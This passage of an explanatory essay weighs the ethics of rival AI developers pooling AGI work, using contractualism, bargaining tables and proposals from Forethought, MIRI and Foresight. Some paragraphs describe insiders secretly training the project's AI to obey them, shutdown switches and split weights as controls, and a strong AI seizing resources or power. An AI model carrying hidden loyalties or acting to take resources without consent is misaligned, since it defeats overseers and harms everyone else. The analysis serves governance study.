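Under this theory, the joint objective must above all avoid serious harm to individuals. Whoever receives the smallest share should not have a stronger complaint than someone else would have under a different division. Denying people a right to leave is also hard to justify, because being trapped in a future they reject is a heavy burden, and developers with billions of galaxies would lose very little by letting them go.

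Refusing to add up complaints causes a problem when making AI safer takes time. Suppose that a slower joint project would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 2% but take ten years longer. A dying patient whom the faster AI would cure dies because of the delay, while each healthy person's risk of being killed in a catastrophe falls by eight percentage points. If we compare people's prospects one person against another, the patient's complaint may be enough to rule out the delay, even though the delay would prevent an expected 640 million deaths among eight billion people. Some contractualists instead compare what finally happens to each person, so that somebody killed in a catastrophe has as strong a complaint as the patient. But this makes it hard to permit any activity that will eventually kill someone, such as air travel.

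### From a deal to a justification

Calder and Northgate might tell everyone else that their pact deserves support because the alternative is a race, which is three times as likely to kill them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the example of a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that the parents will get their child back only if they pay, and that they should therefore pay. The argument may be sound, but the kidnapper cannot use it to justify himself, because he makes its second premise true. Developers who could stop racing are in a similar position, even if their claim about risk is true. The comparison is less apt for a developer that would gladly stop but cannot persuade its rival to.

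Inviting other people to the negotiations does not remove the influence of power. The next table shows how the Nash solution would divide the joint project's yield under different ways of including everyone outside the two developers. Like the developers, these outsiders have linear utility, and they would get nothing from a race.

| Who bargains | Starting point | Calder | Northgate | Everyone else |
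|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two developers | What each expects from a race | 66% | 34% | 0% |
| The developers and one delegate for everyone else | What each expects from a race | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| The developers and each outsider separately | What each expects from a race | 54% | 23% | 22% |
| The developers and one delegate for everyone else | Nothing for anyone | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If the rest of humanity takes part in the bargaining but present power fixes the starting point, it gets only 7%. Even if eight billion people bargained separately, they could not get more than the whole gain from avoiding the race. They would do better with a single delegate and an equal starting point, which would get them a third, but that is still far less than they would get if every person had an equal share.

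Future people cannot send a delegate who knows what they want. The choice between projects will also affect who is born, a difficulty Parfit made famous. Someone living in a bad future that the pact created might never have existed without it, so it is hard to say that the pact made them worse off. Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, nevertheless argues that Scanlon's theory can explain why a policy that puts future people's interests at risk often wrongs those who will later live. On this approach, Calder would owe something to the digital minds it created, but it would not follow that Calder had a duty to any of them to create them.

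The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that animals are left out of the contract. As Animal Ethics, an advocacy organisation, describes his argument, only rational beings can negotiate a contract, and negotiators who know they will be human have no selfish reason to protect animals. Critics reply that a contract can also protect those who did not write it. Scanlon allows that a trustee might speak for a being that cannot speak for itself. Northgate's plan would leave wild animals alone. A trustee might object to the suffering this permits, or might object even more to a plan that removed their habitats.

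A trustee for AI systems is a stranger idea, but *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes replacing control over AIs with a contract that benefits both sides. Its argument depends on treating AIs as agents in a sense that many people would dispute. If the argument is right, the developers would also owe the joint system itself a justification.

### Contractualist approaches to alignment

Gabriel gives a contractualist reason for choosing fair principles over supposedly true ones. Even someone who had discovered the correct morality could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, so building that morality into a powerful AI could become a form of domination. He considers three ways to find principles that people with different values could endorse.

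Many moral traditions support human rights. These rights would clearly forbid the joint system from killing people, but the most widely supported ones give little guidance on what it should do with a galaxy. People choosing from behind the veil of ignorance might favour safety and some human control, and perhaps a requirement that AI bring the greatest benefit to the world's worst-off people. Voting and adding up preferences face a mathematical obstacle, because every rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one violates some mild and reasonable condition. These methods also cannot settle who should have a vote.

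Existing AI guidelines are a poor substitute for agreement. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI principles that found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but wide disagreement about what these principles require. Companies had written the largest share of the guidelines, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were poorly represented. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that principles are legitimate only if people have a recognised right to discuss and influence them. A charter that Calder and Northgate published after settling everything would fail this condition even if most people liked it.

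In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticise two common goals for alignment: following people's intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They think both give incomplete guidance when an AI deals with several parties, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify an AI's behaviour to the people it affects. They would align AI with principles produced by a fair process. For a joint system, this would shift attention from the weights on Calder's and Northgate's utility functions to how people chose the principles and who took part.

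A fair process may not be enough. LaCroix argues that misalignment can also arise because people cannot see or verify what a system does. In predictive policing, for example, the communities most harmed by biased arrest data often have the least ability to correct the system. Outsiders could likewise help write a good charter for the joint system but be unable to tell whether the system was following it. LaCroix therefore wants continuing institutions through which people can contest and change an AI's objectives. It is also unclear who should make the decisions. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Baum and Steingrüber, 2025) compares leaving them to the people affected with leaving them to experts in ethics. Calder would struggle to find experts whom Northgate did not consider partisan.

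Consulting everyone about each decision would be impossibly slow. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an AI approximate what people would agree to, using cheaper methods when less is at stake. It could follow an existing rule, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or simulate a negotiation among those affected. One version of the idea has the AI choose the method m that maximises

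E[Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − C(m)],

where Δuᵢ is what person i gains compared with no cooperation, and C(m) is the cost of the method. A costly simulation is worthwhile if what the AI learns from it improves the agreement by more than the simulation costs.

Because the formula multiplies everyone's gains, an arrangement scores zero before costs if even one affected person gains nothing. This counts heavily against a pact that ignores outsiders. But the formula measures gains against what people would have without cooperation, so a strong developer's lead still strengthens its bargaining position. Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free from coercion, so it matters a great deal whether the prospect of losing a race counts as coercion.

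The researchers tested the approach on 240 short cases involving AI agents. In the hard half, everybody would benefit if the agent broke a familiar rule, for example by opening a protected file that belongs to a colleague nobody can reach. Models told to follow rules used little computation but did badly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but used the most computation, and models told to choose between the two methods fell in between. The researchers set the correct answers by their own contractualist standard, so the results show that models can apply the theory but don't establish that it is right. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that a related theory of how people make moral judgements cannot easily explain their judgements about animals and future generations.

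Simulated consent would also be convenient for developers. Calder could run a model of humanity, report that humanity agreed, and proceed. Levine and colleagues say that actual bargaining matters most in new situations where many parties need a definite agreement, and few cases fit that description better than dividing the future. They also think an AI that serves one person should not be able to harm others severely or permanently, or stop their AIs from pursuing their goals. That limit would apply equally to a single developer's AI and a joint system.

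### Support, permission or constraint

Contractualism supports limits on whoever builds a powerful AI more firmly than it supports pooling. Rawls's and Scanlon's tests do not specify how many developers there should be. A single developer could pass them if it accepted public control, shared the benefits widely and let people leave, while two developers that divided everything between themselves would fail. Gauthier comes closest to recommending a pact between rivals, but people with nothing to trade get the least under his theory.

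Pooling is easier to justify when rivals will otherwise race and none of them can slow down alone. If the race carried a 30% risk of death and a pooled project 10%, an outsider could hardly prefer the race merely because the pooled project had two owners. Each developer would then have a duty to the people it endangers to accept reasonable joint terms, though a verified halt or a common limit on capabilities could also fulfil that duty. Under contractualism, pooling is therefore permissible on demanding terms and preferable to a race, but it is not required where another arrangement would protect people equally well.

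Self-interested developers might refuse those terms. Calder needs about 54% of the joint project's yield to do as well as it would by racing, and Northgate needs about 23%. Everyone else can therefore receive at most 22% before one of the developers would prefer to race. A more generous division would require developers who cared about its fairness, or governments able to prevent the race.

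## Why do some reject pooling?

A pact to pool development could leave one organisation in control of the world's most capable AI. Some critics would object to that even if the pact gave outsiders generous terms and the organisation shared the proceeds fairly. Others object to particular partners, to building such an AI at all, or to deciding so much of the future so soon.

### Nobody left to check the project

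While Calder and Northgate compete, each has staff who understand advanced AI and would gladly expose the other's misconduct. If they merged, all these people would work for the same employer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that combining all Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

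Part of the worry is that pooling would limit public access to advanced AI. Competing companies have to sell good products quickly and cheaply, so the public gets AI that is not far behind the best. A project without competitors could keep its best systems for itself and its government sponsors. It would also work more closely with the US government than each of several projects could, because the president and other officials have limited time.

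At worst, the project could make a coup possible. A few insiders could train its AI to secretly obey them. Few independent experts could discover this, and nobody in the West outside the project would have an AI of similar strength. Designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies fine-tune and sell the project's models, or barring the project from political lobbying. But Forethought has seen no plan that looks nearly robust enough. Companies in a competitive market have to sell access to survive. The project would be a monopoly, so only its rules would make it sell access, and the people in charge may become powerful enough to ignore them.

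Developers with incompatible values could provide part of the missing check. Northgate's engineers would work on the same code as Calder's and would have more reason than any outside rival to report a hidden loyalty to Calder. This is less true of a purely Western project, whose members might mostly answer to one government.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a design that relies on mutual suspicion. The design is modeled on Intelsat and has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea.

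- The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone.
- Decisions about the AI's basic aims, its deployment, or the release of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders.
- Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and at least six would have to agree to unlock them.
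- The leaders of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

The United States could block any decision under these rules, since everyone else has only 48% of the votes. If the safeguards worked, the other founders could stop the United States from changing the AI's aims on its own. But partners who distrust each other can still combine against outsiders. The proposal itself describes its small group of founders as unfair to most of the world's population. It also lists concentration of power among its main doubts about choosing such a project over well-regulated private companies.

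Much could depend on who sits on the project's board. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project might become a world government without anyone planning it. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, whoever controlled the project could automate almost the whole economy, disarm other powers and stop anyone else from building a similar system. The essay gives this as a reason for several democracies to share control, since the others could resist if one of them became authoritarian.

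It also compares how many people different arrangements would represent. Replacing a single ruler with a coalition of 100 million people multiplies the number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This comparison overstates how well the coalition represents people, because it counts everyone whose government has a seat as represented. A German voter, for example, would have only slight and very indirect influence over the board.

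OpenAI would rather have developers keep competing, with all of them regulated. Its November 2026 statement favours a market in which many companies can succeed over a race with a "sole winner". It proposes limits on superintelligence that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Common standards would also stop companies from falling behind because they are careful. OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

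This experience also supports the case for pooling, because it shows how caution puts a developer at a disadvantage when its rivals can carry on. Shared limits would need a referee that could stop any laboratory, and OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will take judgement. Such a referee would also concentrate power, though it would have only a veto, not its own AI. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in a solution that keeps it in business.

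Competition does little to spread power if one company gains a decisive strategic advantage. To prevent this, Forethought's essay on a single Western project suggests that governments could require the leading company to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. They could also make it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one.

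The essay concludes that good design matters more than the number of projects. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then give several companies models to adapt and sell. Calder and Northgate could each keep their own version, and people outside both organisations would have other suppliers.

### Partners that nobody should empower

Some critics would accept a joint project, but only with some partners. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Against racing to AGI* quotes him as a leading supporter of racing, which it opposes.

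The joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose would give China its own version of the best model and about half of the chips. Critics can object that an authoritarian government could use these to watch its citizens and replace police officers who might refuse orders. The United States would then have helped make the regime permanent.

In *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), the philosopher Avishai Margalit offers a way to judge such deals. He defines a rotten compromise as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, meaning one of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat people as human beings. He argues that nobody should make a rotten compromise, even for peace. But he thinks very few compromises are rotten, and that people may sometimes accept a merely shabby one to secure peace. *Political Compromise and Dirty Hands* (2022) discusses "dirty" compromises,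 which people ought to make even though they involve a moral wrong.

Margalit (2006), in *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace*, argues that a compromise can be rotten because of who signs it. His example is the Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia. Margalit thinks that if a democratic German statesman had asked for the same territory on behalf of the Germans living there, the request would have had a moral argument behind it, even if a flawed one. He considers the agreement rotten because Hitler, in his racism, rejected the shared humanity on which morality rests.

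Other compromises are rotten because of their terms. Many of the framers of the US Constitution were admirable, but they accepted slavery and required free states to return people who had escaped. Margalit holds them responsible because abolition was already a real option.

Neither Calder nor Northgate denies that the other's members are human, so neither is a partner like Hitler, but the terms of their deal could still be rotten. If each may do whatever it likes in its own galaxies, both are agreeing in advance to any cruelty that follows. A promise to send back people who fled the other's territory would resemble the American rule that escaped slaves be returned. They could avoid both problems by guaranteeing some basic protections everywhere and letting people leave.

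A deal with an authoritarian state is harder to judge. Margalit warns against helping to maintain an inhuman regime "even passively", which seems to rule out giving one a powerful AI. But he calls few regimes inhuman. In 2009, he said Iran's government was not yet one, although it might be about to become one. So the fact that a government is authoritarian does not mean others must always refuse to deal with it.

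Margalit also considers a compromise with Stalin more acceptable than one with Hitler because, though both led inhuman regimes, Stalin did not reject the idea of a shared humanity. A reviewer in the magazine Commonweal questions whether this difference is enough to justify the distinction. Governments deciding which rivals they could share AI with would face the same difficulty.

Refusing to share may also fail to keep powerful AI away from the regime. A government that is close to building its own will probably continue alone, leaving both sides in a race. Asked about inhuman regimes with nuclear weapons, Margalit said that a deal might be right if the weapons amounted to coercion, but not otherwise. A state close to superintelligence could exert similar pressure. A country far ahead of its rival could not defend a deal on these grounds, since it would be under no such pressure.

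*AGI and World Government* suggests giving authoritarian states benefits but little formal power. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the army. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral project, the figure was only 31%. Outsiders would still need large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, because a state that expected others to rule it might steal the model, neglect safety or attack.

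Under the proposal based on Intelsat, countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI and a share of its equity. China could join, though not as a founder. It might well refuse, since the United States would hold most of the votes. If it refused, the two countries would be racing again.

The proposal also leaves Taiwan out of the founding members to make it easier for China to join. At Munich, other countries also reached an agreement at the expense of Czechoslovakia, which was not a party to it. Taiwan would lose much less than Czechoslovakia did, since it could still apply to join later, so Margalit would probably call this compromise shabby rather than rotten.

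### Should anyone be building it?

MIRI objects more to the technology than to who owns it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* rejects joint construction because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and an international body would know no better than a company. A joint project might remove the pressure to hurry, but its engineers still would not know how to control what they were building.

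Pooling could also make AGI arrive sooner. The proposal based on Intelsat acknowledges this, since it would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. In return, the project would be far enough ahead to pause and resume development. According to the proposal, even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable, but MIRI thinks even five years might not be enough.

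The effect on secrecy is less clear. If more governments take part, more people could leak or steal the technology. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to do it, but it would be a more tempting target. Forethought is unsure which effect would be larger.

MIRI's draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence instead of pooling development. The United States and China would lead the agreement and enforce limits on the number of calculations used to train a model.

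| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

The agreement would ban new training runs as large as the one for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI and develop specialised systems, such as self-driving cars.

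Limits on computing power would not work for long by themselves. MIRI cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, the power needed would fall to a hundredth in just over four years. A model that needed no approval could then be as capable as one at today's upper limit. The agreement would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, though MIRI says banning research is normally a bad idea.

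The halt could last for decades. Before lifting it, governments might require several years of success in solving alignment problems and broad agreement that the methods work. Another possible condition MIRI lists is a globally monitored AI project. MIRI therefore does not object to joint development in principle, but wants people to learn how to do it safely first.

A halt also has risks. MIRI admits that the political will for one does not exist, and that a country might secretly build a superintelligence despite a halt. A joint laboratory that stayed ahead could tolerate some small hidden projects, but a halt would leave no such laboratory to outpace anyone who cheated. If governments began to suspect each other, they might abandon the agreement and race.

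The choice depends heavily on how difficult alignment is. In the invented cases below, the developers race if the halt fails.

| | Alignment is fairly hard | Alignment is extremely hard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe in a race | 30% | 90% |
| Risk if the developers build together now | 10% | 80% |
| Risk if they build after a successful halt | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of success that makes a halt safer than building together | Above 71% | Above 12.5% |

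In the first case, a halt with a probability h of success carries a total risk of 0.02h + 0.3(1 − h), which is less than 10% only when h is above about 71%. If alignment is extremely hard, even a halt that will probably fail is safer than building together. Two people could therefore agree about how well governments keep their promises and still disagree about whether to pool.

A halt could also help authoritarian governments, because inspectors would have to monitor chips and keep track of researchers. MIRI replies that the present course is worse, since a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a good reason to prefer a halt to a race, but a weaker reason to prefer it to a joint project that several governments control. MIRI's case against pooling therefore depends mainly on the difficulty of alignment.

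### Agreements made too soon

Calder and Northgate might make a deal that each later considers foolish. In its essay on early agreements, Forethought distinguishes this from the regret of losing a fair bet. The developers might come to think that their reasoning was bad even given what they knew at the time.

Northgate could give up distant galaxies before it understands what its communities might one day want from them. Something similar happened in Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the nation's wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for very little, and a small number of insiders became enormously rich.

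Even carefully written terms may work badly once the world changes. If a joint project gave every person one vote, Calder could take it over by creating billions of digital citizens. *AGI and World Government* therefore recommends fixing each country's voting power in advance, but concedes that fixed votes could become very unfair as populations changed.

A deal that depends on shared uncertainty has to be made before anyone knows who will win, so the parties can't follow the usual advice to wait. Forethought suggests several ways to make early deals less dangerous. One is to let an AI that both parties trust cancel the deal later if it rested on a serious misjudgement. The AI would have to distinguish misjudgement from bad luck, because whoever lost would have a strong incentive to claim that the deal had been a mistake.

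Another option is to limit how much anyone can promise. Forethought's example is a rule that individuals may stake no more than 10% of their future resources. Suppose the two powers in its evenly matched race for 10,000 units followed a similar rule, so that the winner kept 9,000 units and gave the loser 1,000. A power with logarithmic utility would value this gamble as much as √(9,000 × 1,000) = 3,000 guaranteed units. Without the rule, it would value the race at only 100 guaranteed units, while an even split would give it 5,000.

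The smaller promise, which gives the loser 10% of the resources, provides about 87% of the gain in expected utility that an even split would, and leaves the winner free to reconsider how to use the other 90%. But the winner would also be nine times as rich as the loser, so the promise does much more to insure the powers against losing than to keep them in balance. It would not raise expected utility for parties whose utility is linear in resources.

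The parties could also make the arrangement temporary. Under the proposal based on Intelsat, members would agree on permanent rules no more than five years after AGI arrived or by 2045, whichever came first. By then they could get advice from much better AI, but whoever controlled the project might prefer to keep the temporary rules.

### Many societies instead of one system

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes research on emerging technologies, opposes a single dominant AI, even one that tries to serve everybody. Its *Welcome New Players* argues that civilisation is already a kind of superintelligence that combines the knowledge of a vast number of people and institutions, none of which has to accept a common goal. It concludes that developers should bring AIs into this system of voluntary cooperation instead of combining everyone's preferences in one agent.

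The essay compares this to seL4, the core of a computer operating system. The core applies a few simple rules that let specialised programs work together, and does not need to contain the knowledge in each program. Rules about property and contracts could similarly let Calder and Northgate trade galaxies, try different ways of living, and copy what worked, without agreeing on what makes the future good.

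Foresight also points to the US Constitution, which divides power among institutions that obstruct each other. This makes government slower, but the framers cared more about avoiding tyranny than about finding the best possible policy. A joint system that maximises a weighted sum of utilities puts finding the best policy first. If the developers have left something important out of their utility functions, the system may sacrifice it everywhere at once. Separate societies would make different mistakes, and some might avoid the worst ones.

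However, voluntary cooperation depends on a balance of power. Foresight accepts that cooperation could break down if one participant became nearly as large as the rest of the world combined. A fast enough advance in AI could produce such a participant, which would then respect other people's property only if it wanted to. Calder and Northgate might need an agreement to limit their AIs or share resources just to keep the balance that voluntary trade requires.

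Foresight responds to the problem of much stronger AIs by appealing to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by specialising and trading with others. But an AI strong enough to take people's land and energy might gain more by taking them than by trading. Foresight grants that an AI's desire for resources becomes dangerous once it can act without others' consent.

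A system of cooperation can also leave people out. Enslaved people were not parties to the Constitution that Foresight admires, and Margalit considers its acceptance of slavery a rotten compromise. Similarly, Foresight says animals have suffered because no voluntary rules govern how people treat them. Separate societies would still need common protections for anyone, human or digital, who could not bargain or leave.

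### How far each objection reaches

| Objection | One laboratory, separate versions | One joint system | Treaty on future resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| It removes rivals who could expose misconduct | Applies, though partners can watch each other | Applies most strongly | Does not apply, since projects stay separate |
| It empowers an unacceptable partner | Applies, since the partner gets its own AI | Applies, though the partner cannot act alone | Applies, since the partner gets resources |
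| It brings dangerous AI sooner | Applies if the partners combine chips and staff | Applies if the partners combine chips and staff | Mostly does not apply |
| It spreads secrets | Applies | Applies, though splitting the weights helps | Does not apply |
| It locks in immature views | Applies mainly to the terms of the partnership | Applies to everything the AI controls | Applies to the shares, but not to their use |

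The objection to unacceptable partners applies to every form of pooling, because every form gives each partner something valuable. Lock-in is also a risk in every form if the terms are permanent. MIRI's argument about alignment applies to any arrangement under which somebody builds a superintelligence too soon, whether that is a treaty on future resources that lets development continue or separate companies under weak common standards.

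Foresight's objection to combining everyone's preferences in one agent applies only to a joint system. Developers with separate versions can keep different aims, and a treaty lets each side change its mind about what to do with its share. A treaty also avoids most of the danger from sharing secrets and merging projects. But Calder and Northgate would still develop their AIs separately. Unless they also agreed on safety, either could cause a catastrophe before there was anything to divide.
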